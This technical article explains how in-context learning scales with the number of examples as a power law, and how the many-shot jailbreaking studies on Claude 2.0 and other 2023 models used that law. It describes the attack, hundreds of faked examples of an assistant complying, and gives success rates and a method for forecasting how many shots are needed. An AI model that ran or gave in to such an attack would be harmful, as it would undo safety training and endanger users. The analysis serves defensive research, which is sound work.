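# Power-law scaling of many-shot in-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking

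## Shots, likelihoods and how to read a power law

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from its prompt alone. For example, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a user can put a few labelled reviews in the prompt, followed by an unlabelled one. The model will usually supply the missing label. The model's weights do not change, and the examples affect its output only while they stay in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces the first demonstration of this ability to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020.

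More examples in a prompt usually help a model do a task, and by 2024 a prompt could hold hundreds of them. That year, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that hundreds of examples of an assistant misbehaving can lead a model to misbehave too, despite its training to refuse. The effect grew with the number of examples and followed a power law, and Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. Much of the later research is about how steep these curves are and whether a developer can flatten the harmful ones without affecting the useful ones.

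### Tokens, windows and shots

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 characters of English for Claude models. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. In early 2023, a typical window was around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists a million tokens for each of the four latest Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000.

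A shot is one worked example in a prompt, consisting of a question and its answer. A zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. At 300 tokens per shot, a 4,000-token context window fits 13 shots and a million-token window fits more than 3,000. Older models' context windows were too small for anyone to trace a curve out to a thousand shots of that length.

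### Training for safety

Developers shape a model's behaviour mostly by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but, as Anthropic points out, not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. It also has not been specifically trained to refuse requests.

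That comes afterwards, usually by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests with the responses it wants and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. When someone asks for help with a weapon, the desired response is a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores often come from people's rankings of alternative responses, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

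Both methods change the model's weights before anyone uses it. Examples in a prompt come later and affect the same probabilities. In a many-shot jailbreak, training has made the harmful answer unlikely, and each example of an assistant giving such an answer makes it slightly more likely.

### Counting successes and measuring likelihood

The obvious measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the model gives the harmful response. A person or a model has to judge each response. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0, with about a dozen hand-labelled examples in its prompt, and its judgments matched human labels on roughly 98 percent of 2,000 test responses.

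A success rate is easy to understand, but it can fail to show changes when harmful answers are rare. Suppose ten examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. A researcher who samples a hundred responses before and a hundred after will almost certainly count zero both times, though the answer has become a thousand times more likely. More sampling costs money, and the judge's errors soon limit how much it helps. A classifier that is wrong about one response in fifty won't distinguish a success rate of 0.01 percent from zero.

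Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids the need to count successes. The researcher fixes a particular response in advance, runs the model over the prompt and response together, and records the probability the model gives to that response. The NLL is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so a lower NLL means a more likely response. A response the model is certain to give has an NLL of 0, one with an even chance has 0.69, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance has 4.6. In the case just described, the NLL drops from 16.1 to 9.2, a large change that is easy to detect. Researchers who want to fit a curve prefer NLL because it shows the effect of the examples long before there are any successes to count.

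The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. The NLL of the answer is therefore the sum of the NLLs of its tokens, and it depends heavily on length. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.14 has an NLL of about 2. A 200-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.2 has an NLL of about 322, even if the model would readily write much the same thing in other words. Values in the hundreds on a chart of long answers therefore don't by themselves indicate strong resistance.

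To get a curve from single answers, Anil and colleagues averaged over many final questions and many selections of examples. They saved a good deal of computation by measuring every answer in a list of question-answer pairs. In a list of 128 pairs, the first answer has no examples before it, the second has one, and so on, so one pass of the model gives 128 measurements, each at a different number of shots. Averaging over many such lists gives the whole curve.

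NLL also has weaknesses. It is calculated on wording that the researcher chose, but a model may comply in quite different words, so *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* treats it as a proxy for jailbroken behaviour. Calculating NLL also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide, so Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison. A falling NLL means that an answer is becoming more probable, but it translates directly into a success rate only for very short answers, such as yes or no.

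### The law and its three constants

The law that Anil and colleagues fitted is

NLL(n) = C n^(-alpha) + K

where n is the number of shots and the other letters are constants, which the researcher estimates from the data.

K is the value that NLL approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. For long answers it is likely to be above zero, because even a model that has completely adopted the behaviour can phrase its answer in many ways, and the test response is only one of them.

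C scales the part of the NLL above the floor. When n is 1, the first term equals C, so the NLL after one example is C + K.

The exponent, alpha, determines how quickly the first term falls as the number of examples grows. With C at 10 and alpha at 0.5, the term is 10 after one shot, 5 after four, 2.5 after sixteen and 1 after a hundred. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies it by 2^(-0.5), or about 0.71. If alpha were 0.1, a doubling would reduce it by only 7 percent. The proportional reduction depends on the ratio between two numbers of shots, so going from 500 examples to 1,000 achieves the same proportional reduction as going from one to two. Each further example lowers the term by less than the one before, but still lowers it.

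Researchers usually plot these curves on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C - alpha log n

and this is the equation of a straight line. Its height at n = 1 is log C, hence the name intercept, and it falls with slope alpha. (Strictly the slope is minus alpha, but it is customary to drop the sign, so that a "higher" or "steeper" slope means faster learning.) Anil and colleagues read the intercept as a measure of how likely the behaviour is with no examples at all. That is a reasonable gloss and not quite what the formula gives, since zero has no place on a logarithmic axis and n^(-alpha) is infinite there. The fitted line starts at one shot.

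A positive K bends the line. It starts out falling and then levels off towards the floor, as these values show for C = 10 and alpha = 0.5:

| Shots | NLL if K = 0 | NLL if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Without a floor, every hundredfold increase in shots divides the NLL by ten. With the floor, the first such increase divides it by 5.5 and the second by only 1.8.

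Assuming that K is zero when it isn't makes the exponent look too low. Suppose a researcher makes this assumption with data up to 100 shots from the model with the floor. A straight line through the values at 1 and 100 shots gives an exponent of 0.37 instead of the true 0.5. Extending the line to 10,000 shots gives an NLL of 0.36, about a third of the true value. Exponent and floor are therefore hard to tell apart over a short range of shots, and a curve that looks flatter after a change to the model may have a lower exponent or a higher floor.

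Intercepts are also comparable only when they come from the same set of answers. If every test answer were twice as long, with tokens about as predictable as before, all the NLLs would double. C and K would double too, but alpha would not change, so exponents can be compared across different sets of answers a little more safely.

Earlier studies had found a power law in ordinary text with no worked examples. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss (its average NLL per token) falls as a power law in the token's position within a 1,024-token context. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, found that loss follows a power law plus a constant as the context grows, up to 32,768 tokens. In their largest model, doubling the context multiplied the part of the loss above the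 constant by about 0.7, much as in the example with alpha at 0.5.

Kaplan and colleagues left open why text should behave like this, suggesting either long-range correlations in language or something general about the models and their training. More recent evidence points at least partly to language. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated how uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the preceding text grows. Using the early part of each curve, they fitted exponents of about 0.33 for a collection of machine-written short stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. Three different model designs gave consistent values on the stories. However, a list of separate questions and answers is not running text, so it may not follow the same law.

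### How many examples does it take?

The formula also gives the number of examples at which a behaviour becomes likely enough to matter. Call the NLL at that point L. Setting the law equal to L and subtracting K from both sides gives

C n^(-alpha) = L - K

Dividing by C and turning both sides upside down gives

n^alpha = C / (L - K)

and raising both sides to the power 1/alpha leaves the number of shots needed:

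n* = (C / (L - K))^(1/alpha)

This works only if L is above K. If the floor is at or above the target, no number of examples will reach it.

With C = 10, alpha = 0.5, K = 0 and L = 1 (an NLL that corresponds to a probability of about 0.37), n* is 10 squared, or 100 shots. If safety training doubles C and leaves alpha unchanged, n* rises to 20 squared, or 400 shots. If it instead halves alpha to 0.25 and leaves C unchanged, n* rises to 10 to the fourth power, or 10,000 shots.

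| | C | alpha | Shots needed | Tokens, at 300 per shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 30,000 |
| C doubled | 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Alpha halved | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 3,000,000 |

None of these prompts would fit in a 4,000-token window. A million-token window would easily hold the first two but not the third.

Anil and colleagues write that the number of shots needed grows exponentially with the intercept. This is the same relationship as the fourfold rise from doubling C, if the intercept is taken as log C, the height on the logarithmic axis. With alpha at 0.5, each unit increase in the intercept (in natural logarithms) multiplies C by 2.7 and the required shots by 7.4. Anil and colleagues allow that this might be enough protection for a model with a limited context window.

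Raising C still only delays the attack. As long as alpha is unchanged and the floor lies below L, some finite number of examples will reach the target however large C becomes, and context windows have been growing quickly. Halving alpha is also only a delay, though a far longer one. But the number of shots needed rises steeply as alpha approaches zero. At alpha = 0.05 the example requires 10^20 shots, far more than any context window could hold, and at exactly zero the line is flat and further examples make no difference. Anil and colleagues therefore regard an exponent close to zero as the ideal result of a defence, with a higher floor as the other possibility. Either change would have to apply to harmful behaviour alone, because a model with an exponent near zero on every task would no longer get better at anything from the examples in its prompt.

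## Hundreds of examples on ordinary tasks

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. To test this, they measured the NLL of the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 on six public question sets unrelated to harm. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, CommonsenseQA everyday knowledge, and LogiQA logical reasoning. The task in Winogrande is to choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and the task in CREAK is to judge whether a claim is true. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception.

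Negative log-likelihood (NLL) followed a power law on all six tasks, out to about 128 examples. Anil and colleagues call this "some evidence" that in-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking share a mechanism. They are right to be cautious, because many otherwise dissimilar processes follow power laws. But if the mechanism is the same, a developer who weakens it to stop jailbreaks may also weaken the model's ability to learn from examples.

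For an older family of models, Anil and colleagues tried a bounded version of the law that also covers prompts with no examples:

NLL(n) = C (1 + n/n_c)^(-alpha) + K

The term n_c is an additional constant to estimate. The curve is nearly flat well below n_c and follows the usual power law well above it, and at n = 0 the NLL is C + K. This form closely fitted the results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), though an extra constant would improve almost any fit. If the bounded law is right, a straight line fitted across both the flat and power-law parts of the curve will underestimate the exponent.

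### Series of numbers

Nobody knows the lowest NLL that a perfect model could reach on a question set, so this floor must be estimated too. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, avoided this problem by generating series from rules they chose. They gave LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta trained on text, around a thousand steps of a series with no instructions. The values were typically written as three-digit numbers separated by commas. At each step, they compared the model's probabilities for the possible next values with the true probabilities.

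The series came from six systems:

- a Markov chain, in which the current state (one of four) sets the odds for the next
- Brownian motion, a continuous random walk
- geometric Brownian motion, a random walk often used to model share prices
- the logistic map, a formula for population growth that produces chaos
- the logistic map with random noise added
- the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere.

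For the random systems, Liu and colleagues measured error by the Bhattacharyya distance. To compute it, they took the square root of the product of the true probability and the model's probability at each possible value, summed these, and took minus the logarithm of the sum. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. For the deterministic systems, where the next value is certain, the distance reduces to half the NLL plus a constant. This fluctuated too much to be useful, so they used the squared difference between the true value and the mean of the model's prediction.

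A perfect prediction scores zero on both measures, so the fitted law needs no floor:

L = (D_in / D_c)^alpha

D_in is the number of steps in the prompt and D_c is a fitted constant. Alpha has to be negative here for the error to fall. Apart from the sign of alpha, this is the first term of the many-shot law, with K set to zero.

Four of the six systems followed the law, but the error on the other two, both random walks, stopped falling after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to random walks continuing to drift to values they have not visited before, while the other four systems settle into a stable range. As a random walk continues, its early steps look less and less like its recent ones, and the model may be ignoring the early ones. If so, adding more history would not help.

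Much simpler learners produced similar curves. One, used on the Markov chains, just counted how often each state followed each other state. Another, used on the noisy logistic map, was a small neural network trained from scratch for each series length. The power law may therefore have less to do with language models than with how quickly any reasonable learner's estimate of a rule improves with more observations.

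### Accuracy with a thousand examples

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately models sort short texts into categories, such as the reason for a message to a bank. It used five datasets, with between 6 and 151 categories each. Most of the models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, including one whose context window other researchers had extended to 80,000 tokens.

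Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by up to 50.8 percentage points. For the 80,000-token model, the average gain over the five sets was 36.8 points. Part of the reason is that ten examples can't show all 151 categories, and a model that has never seen a category's name has little chance of using it correctly.

The choice of examples also mattered less with so many in the prompt. On the banking set, choosing the examples most similar to the test question gained 51.5 points over random choice when the prompt held one example, but 4.9 points when it held 1,500. Randomly reordering 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as reordering 10.

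However, on the set with 151 categories, sorting the examples by category lowered the score of a 32,000-token version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples. Bertsch and colleagues take this to mean that each example is more useful when examples from other categories are nearby.

They also tested two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with 50 to 3,000 examples from the same set. Accuracy rose, then levelled off fairly early. Even after that, the models kept giving fewer answers that matched no category, so the later examples were still having an effect. Each point came from a single run over the test questions, so small differences on the curves mean little. A strong model may also have less to gain from examples, since it can work out what most of the categories mean from their names.

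### Tasks that gain little or get worse

Classification is among the tasks that benefit most from added examples. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested classification, summarisation, translation and reasoning with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. As the prompts grew, classification improved steadily, while summarisation improved more and more slowly. Translation and reasoning showed no clear trend, although strong models improved at mathematics when the examples contained full solutions.

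To find out how the models used the examples, Zou and colleagues then removed either the tenth most similar to the test question or the tenth least similar. On classification tasks, removing the most similar examples lowered scores far more. On two of these tasks, models given only the most similar tenth scored nearly as well as with the full set. For most other tasks, it made little difference which tenth was removed, and Zou and colleagues conclude that those tasks require a model to learn from all the examples together. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three of the larger models.

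| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | similar examples suffice | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | all examples needed | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | similar examples suffice | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | all examples needed | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | similar examples suffice | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
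| Qwen2 72B | all examples needed | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

On the tasks that need all the examples, Mistral Nemo and two of the small Phi-3 models scored three to five points lower at 16,000 tokens than where they had started, while the larger models' scores barely changed. These drops are smaller than the headline finding suggests, which was that many models drop significantly at only 16,000 tokens. The steep drops came at 128,000 tokens, and Qwen2 72B did not have one.

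Those collapses probably have more to do with long inputs than with examples. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B repeated itself, got stuck in loops and made an arithmetic mistake that it did not make with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect that its training is the cause, since the long documents used in its fine-tuning averaged about 38,000 tokens. The researchers also repeated examples when a dataset was too small to fill the window, so some of the longest prompts contained little new material.

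### Models that reason before answering

Results on reasoning tasks changed with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 worked solutions in the prompt. Models that answer directly were erratic on mathematics and detective stories and often got worse as examples were added. Even a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B could lose accuracy. On mathematics, the reasoning models QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly kept improving with more examples.

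On geometry problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 66.2 percent with 16 solutions in its prompt and 73.1 percent with 128, while writing 24 percent less reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored only 65.8 percent with the same 128 solutions. The examples seem to have taught the model a method, but it still needed to reason to apply it.

Examples that resemble the question are useful for classification, but they were a poor choice here. Chung and colleagues found that the most similar solutions did worse than the least similar ones. Two geometry questions, for example, can share most of their words but need different methods. The order of the solutions mattered more as their number grew, whereas Bertsch and colleagues had found that order mattered less in classification as examples were added.

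Badly chosen examples can sharply reduce accuracy. In one comparison in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1 to 26.5 percent. The retrieved examples were much longer and came from problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The paper attributes the drop to both the length and distraction from the question at hand. But the comparison covers only settings in which examples already did worse than a plain request to reason step by step. For translation, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites earlier findings that, even among prompts with hundreds of examples, the best result may come from fewer than the maximum.

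Newer models make use of very long inputs. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window and with a million-token window on 42 agentic tasks lasting up to 12 hours. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though it could also keep notes in files. But the window held the agent's own work rather than example questions and answers, so the result does not show how performance changes with the number of shots.

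### Better likelihoods without better scores

NLL can fall smoothly on reasoning and trivia questions while accuracy on similar tasks stays flat or falls. This is possible because NLL depends on the probability the model gives the right answer, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Suppose a question has two possible answers and examples raise the probability of the right one from 0.6 to 0.95. The NLL falls from 0.51 to 0.05, but accuracy doesn't change because the model already ranked the right answer first.

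*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that the Falcon models' probabilities on film reviews kept improving with more examples long after their accuracy had levelled off.

Accuracy can even fall while the average NLL improves. Take two questions, each with two possible answers:

| | Probability of right answer, few examples | Many examples |
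|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Question B | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average NLL | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 0% |

The average NLL improves because the gain on question A is much larger than the loss on question B. But the model still answers A incorrectly, and it now answers B incorrectly too.

Long answers add a further complication, because their NLL can fall substantially while the model's chance of getting the reasoning right stays the same. For example, a worked solution of 200 tokens might have 190 tokens of routine wording and 10 that carry the reasoning. If examples teach the model the routine wording, the probability of each routine token might rise from 0.7 to 0.8 while each reasoning token stays at 0.5. The NLL of the solution then falls by a third, from about 75 to 49, but the chance of getting all ten reasoning tokens right is still about one in a thousand.

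The six question sets also went up to only about 128 examples, many of them short, whereas the worst drops in accuracy came with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Zou and colleagues scored answers and did not measure likelihoods, so their results do not show whether NLL would have kept falling at that length or risen along with the loops and bad arithmetic.

NLL is still a useful measure. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) used it during development because it is smoother than task scores and less sensitive to formatting, and found that loss still falls as context accumulates. But a power law in NLL is poor evidence that the next thousand examples will produce more correct answers.

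### A head that takes an average

Anil and colleagues also used a toy model to explain why the curve should be a power law. The model is a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its key part is an attention head, which collects information from earlier tokens and passes on a weighted average.

In the toy model, early layers condense each example into a vector (a list of numbers) at the example's last token. One head then takes the plain average of those vectors, and the remaining layers combine that average with the new question to produce an answer. If the examples pair a banana with yellow and grass with green, the average would represent something like "give the colour", and the later layers would apply that to a question about the sky.

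The mathematics is easiest to follow if each vector is a single number. Call the numbers v_1 to v_n, and suppose they are independent draws with mean m and variance s^2. The head computes

h = (v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_n) / n

Let f(h) be the probability of the answer, given the average h and a fixed final question. With unlimited examples, h would equal m, so the limiting probability is f(m). With n examples, the error d = h - m has mean zero and variance s^2/n, because averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n.

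If f is smooth, a Taylor expansion approximates it near m:

f(m + d) = f(m) + f'(m) d + (1/2) f''(m) d^2 + ...

Now average over all the sets of examples that the prompt could have contained. The first-order term vanishes, since d is as likely to push the probability up as down, to first order. The average of d^2 is s^2/n. That leaves

average of f(h) = f(m) + f''(m) s^2 / (2n) + smaller terms

so the expected probability approaches its limit as 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

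For real vectors, the product f''(m) s^2 becomes Tr(HS), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, S is the covariance matrix of the example vectors, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second-order term is then Tr(HS)/(2n). Anil and colleagues give Tr(HS)/n because they left out the factor of one half from the Taylor expansion. The case f(h) = h^2 confirms the correction. Its exact average is m^2 + s^2/n and its second derivative is 2, so the formula with the half gives the exact average, while the formula without it gives m^2 + 2s^2/n. The error affects the constant but not the exponent.

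The same expansion works for -ln f(h) if the limiting probability is above zero, so NLL also approaches its floor as 1/n. NLL falls toward that floor only if the second-order term, which depends on the curvature, is positive. Otherwise, adding examples would make the answer less likely on average.

The same exponent can also come from the marker at the start of the text, which attention heads usually give some weight. With n examples in the prompt, the marker's share of a head's attention shrinks roughly as 1/n, and so does the distortion it causes in the average.

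Anil and colleagues left it to later work to test how realistic this is, and classification experiments give mixed support. Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy barely fell when examples could attend only to others nearby, as long as the final question could attend to all of them. That fits a model in which examples are processed more or less separately and combined at the final question. But a plain average doesn't depend on the order of the examples, and sorting them by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. A plain average also gives every example equal weight, while the models that Zou and colleagues tested relied heavily on the tenth of examples most similar to the question.

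### What sets the exponent

An exponent of 1 is expected whenever a learner has a small, fixed number of quantities to estimate. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) derives this for a model that predicts the next flip of a coin with unknown bias, where each sequence comes from one coin. After n flips, the error in the estimated bias is typically of order n^(-1/2). When this error is small, the loss in excess of the best possible prediction grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss falls as 1/n. Transformers trained on many such coins followed this prediction.

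Harder tasks require the model to estimate more from the examples. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) studied prompts in which each example gives D input numbers and their weighted sum as the output. The weights are hidden and change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the prompt's P examples. Their theory uses a simplified form of attention to make the mathematics tractable.

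In the easiest version every direction of the input matters equally, the outputs contain no noise and the model has one layer. That layer amounts to a single step of gradient descent, which starts from a guess of zero and moves towards the examples by a step of size g. The expected squared error, as a share of the error from always guessing zero, is

1 - 2g + g^2 (1 + D/P)

The best step is g = 1/(1 + D/P), which gives an error of 1/(1 + P/D). With 20 hidden weights, the error is 0.5 after 20 examples and about 0.09 after 200. For long prompts it is close to D/P, so the exponent is again 1. (The paper prints the square of this result, which would make the exponent 2, but its own formula for the loss gives the unsquared version.) A model of unlimited depth has a lower error, which doesn't follow a power law because it falls linearly and reaches zero at P = D, when there are as many examples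 as unknowns.

In real data, some directions usually matter more than others. Bordelon and colleagues therefore assume that importance declines across directions, so that the part of the answer lying beyond the first k directions shrinks as k^(-νβ), where ν and β describe the data. Given enough depth, width and training, the error then falls with the number of examples, P, as P^(-νβ). Roughly, P examples are enough to learn the P most important directions, and the remaining error comes from the rest. The exponent is lower when importance declines slowly. Limits on depth, width and training add error terms that do not depend on P, so a longer prompt can't remove them.

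*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) studied a very crude forecaster for chaotic systems. It searches the series for the stretch most like the latest one and copies what came next. This lookup method also reproduces the power law that Liu and colleagues found, and Zhang and Gilpin link its exponent to the system's fractal dimension, a measure of how much space its states fill. With more history, the closest match gets closer, but only slowly when there are many dimensions to fill. In d dimensions, the distance to the nearest of n points typically shrinks as n^(-1/d), so halving it takes four times as much history in two dimensions and 16 times as much in four. Classification relies on the most similar examples, so it may have more in common with this method than with averaging.

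Measured exponents cover much of the range that the theories allow. Mehta and Gupta (2025), in *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on three kinds of artificial task and fitted the fall in error with the number of examples. The paper's table of predicted exponents for model size lists 0.33 for a two-level decision tree, but its theorem gives 0.17. The measurements for examples do not depend on that theorem, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. The last two rows of the table below give Cagnetta and colleagues' figures for running text, which count tokens rather than shots.

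| Task | Exponent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging head | 1 | theory |
| Coins of unknown bias | 1 | theory, checked on trained transformers |
| Regression, equal directions, one layer | 1 | theory |
| Linear regression | 0.98 | measured by Mehta and Gupta |
| Regression with few relevant inputs | 0.51 | measured by Mehta and Gupta |
| Decision trees | 0.43 | measured by Mehta and Gupta |
| Machine-written stories | 0.33 | estimated from text |
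| Wikipedia articles | 0.27 | estimated from text |

An exponent near 1 therefore doesn't prove that there is an averaging head, since coin flips and regression give the same value for other reasons. An exponent well below 1 is evidence against a single averaging head, unless the researcher missed a floor or fitted too short a range. If the exponent depends mainly on what can be learned from the examples, making a behaviour less likely initially will not by itself change how fast a model learns it.

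## The 2024 many-shot jailbreaking experiments on Claude 2.0 and other models

Safety training makes a harmful answer unlikely at the start of a prompt. Anil and colleagues measured how quickly examples can make it likely again. Researchers already knew that a few examples could be enough for some models. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) listed "few-shot hacking" as a type of jailbreak, and *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported an 81 percent success rate on GPT-4. Longer context windows allowed Anil and colleagues to try hundreds of examples.

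Each prompt ended with a new request, and the attack succeeded if the model responded as the assistant in the examples had. The basic attack worked only through the companies' APIs, not through chat services such as ChatGPT.

Anthropic published the work on 2 April 2024, after briefing other developers in confidence and putting some protections in place. It argued that the attack was simple enough that others would soon find it anyway. The five models in the experiments (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) all date from 2023, so the success rates below don't describe current models.

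### What counted as misbehaviour

Anil and colleagues used three test sets. The first held about 10,000 malicious requests, in four categories, that would break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers read 200 from each category to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful. Claude 2.0 then classified each response as a refusal or as potentially harmful.

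The second set consisted of yes-or-no questions that test for malevolent personality traits, mainly psychopathy but also narcissism, Machiavellianism, a drive to acquire resources and a belief that the ends justify the means. Each trait had 2,000 questions.

The third set had 568 ordinary questions written by people, and the model failed if it insulted the user. This set tests whether examples can change a model's behavior when the question contains nothing to refuse.

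### Success rates

With one, two or four examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to no more than 0.78 percent of the malicious requests in any category. The table gives the percentages for eight or more examples.

| Examples | Deception | Discrimination | Violent or hateful content | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 5.86 | 1.95 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
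| 32 | 18.36 | 8.20 | 3.91 | 11.72 |
| 64 | 36.72 | 33.20 | 13.67 | 31.25 |
| 128 | 51.17 | 64.45 | 28.91 | 39.84 |
| 205 | 72.66 | 67.58 | 39.06 | 57.42 |

The deception rate rose about thirtyfold between eight and 64 examples, so a safety test that stopped at eight would have found very little wrong.

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each is evidently based on 256 responses. The 1.17 percent rate for deception represents three responses. The classifier was wrong about roughly one response in fifty, or about five in 256, so the smallest rates could be entirely due to classifier error. However, several of the lowest rates are exactly zero, which suggests that the classifier rarely mistook a refusal for a harmful answer.

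The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to that length. That fits three of the categories, but discrimination rose only three points between 128 and 205 examples, which is too little to distinguish a slow rise from a plateau with samples of this size. They also write that the attack "works consistently" at 256 examples, which is generous for violent content, where it still failed on most requests at 205.

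Claude 2.0 took fewer examples to jailbreak on the other two sets. It insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90 percent of the time by 256. On the personality questions, it gave the malevolent answer almost every time with more than 128 examples in the prompt. Dangerous requests took the most examples, probably because developers train models hardest to refuse them.

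Anil and colleagues used only the psychopathy questions to compare different companies' models. All five models reached a rate close to 100 percent at around 128 examples, and all five negative log-likelihood (NLL) curves became straight lines on log-log axes once there were enough examples. Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited how many examples it could be tested with. These results are strong evidence that the weakness was general for one-word answers about personality, but the evidence is weaker for detailed harmful instructions because the table of rates covers only Claude 2.0.

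The results have no error bars. Anil and colleagues used their compute to test more datasets rather than measure each one precisely, because they thought a trend across many tasks was more informative. The overall pattern is far too large to be chance, but small differences between curves may not be real. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments exactly, because most of the data, code and models are proprietary.

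### Forecasting a longer prompt from shorter ones

Developers can use a power law to predict the effect of a longer prompt before running it. Suppose a developer had tested the deception requests with up to 64 examples. The raw rates are hard to extrapolate. A straight line through 1.17 percent at 8 examples and 36.72 percent at 64 reaches 77 percent at 128 examples and 126 percent at 205, which is impossible.

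The power law needs minus the natural logarithm of each rate, here called L. This is 4.447 at 8 examples and 1.002 at 64. On log-log axes, the slope of the line through those two points is

alpha = ln(4.447 / 1.002) / ln(64 / 8) = 1.490 / 2.079 = 0.72

and the line itself is

L(n) = 1.002 (n / 64)^(-0.72)

Going from 64 examples to 128 multiplies L by 2^(-0.72), or 0.61. This brings L to 0.610 and the forecast success rate to e^(-0.610), or 54 percent. For 205 examples, the same calculation gives an L of 0.435 and a rate of 65 percent.

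| Examples | Measured rate | Measured L | L on the line | Rate on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 4.447 | 4.447 | 1% |
| 16 | 6% | 2.837 | 2.706 | 7% |
| 32 | 18% | 1.695 | 1.646 | 19% |
| 64 | 37% | 1.002 | 1.002 | 37% |
| 128 | 51% | 0.670 | 0.610 | 54% |
| 205 | 73% | 0.319 | 0.435 | 65% |

The line passes close to the two middle points, which were not used to fit it. Its forecast for 128 examples is three percentage points too high, about what chance would produce with 256 responses. Its forecast for 205 examples is eight percentage points too low. Chance in that one measurement would rarely produce such a large gap, but the forecast also has error. If the classifier had counted one harmful response at 8 examples instead of three, the forecast for 205 would have been 68 percent. If it had counted six, the forecast would have been 62 percent.

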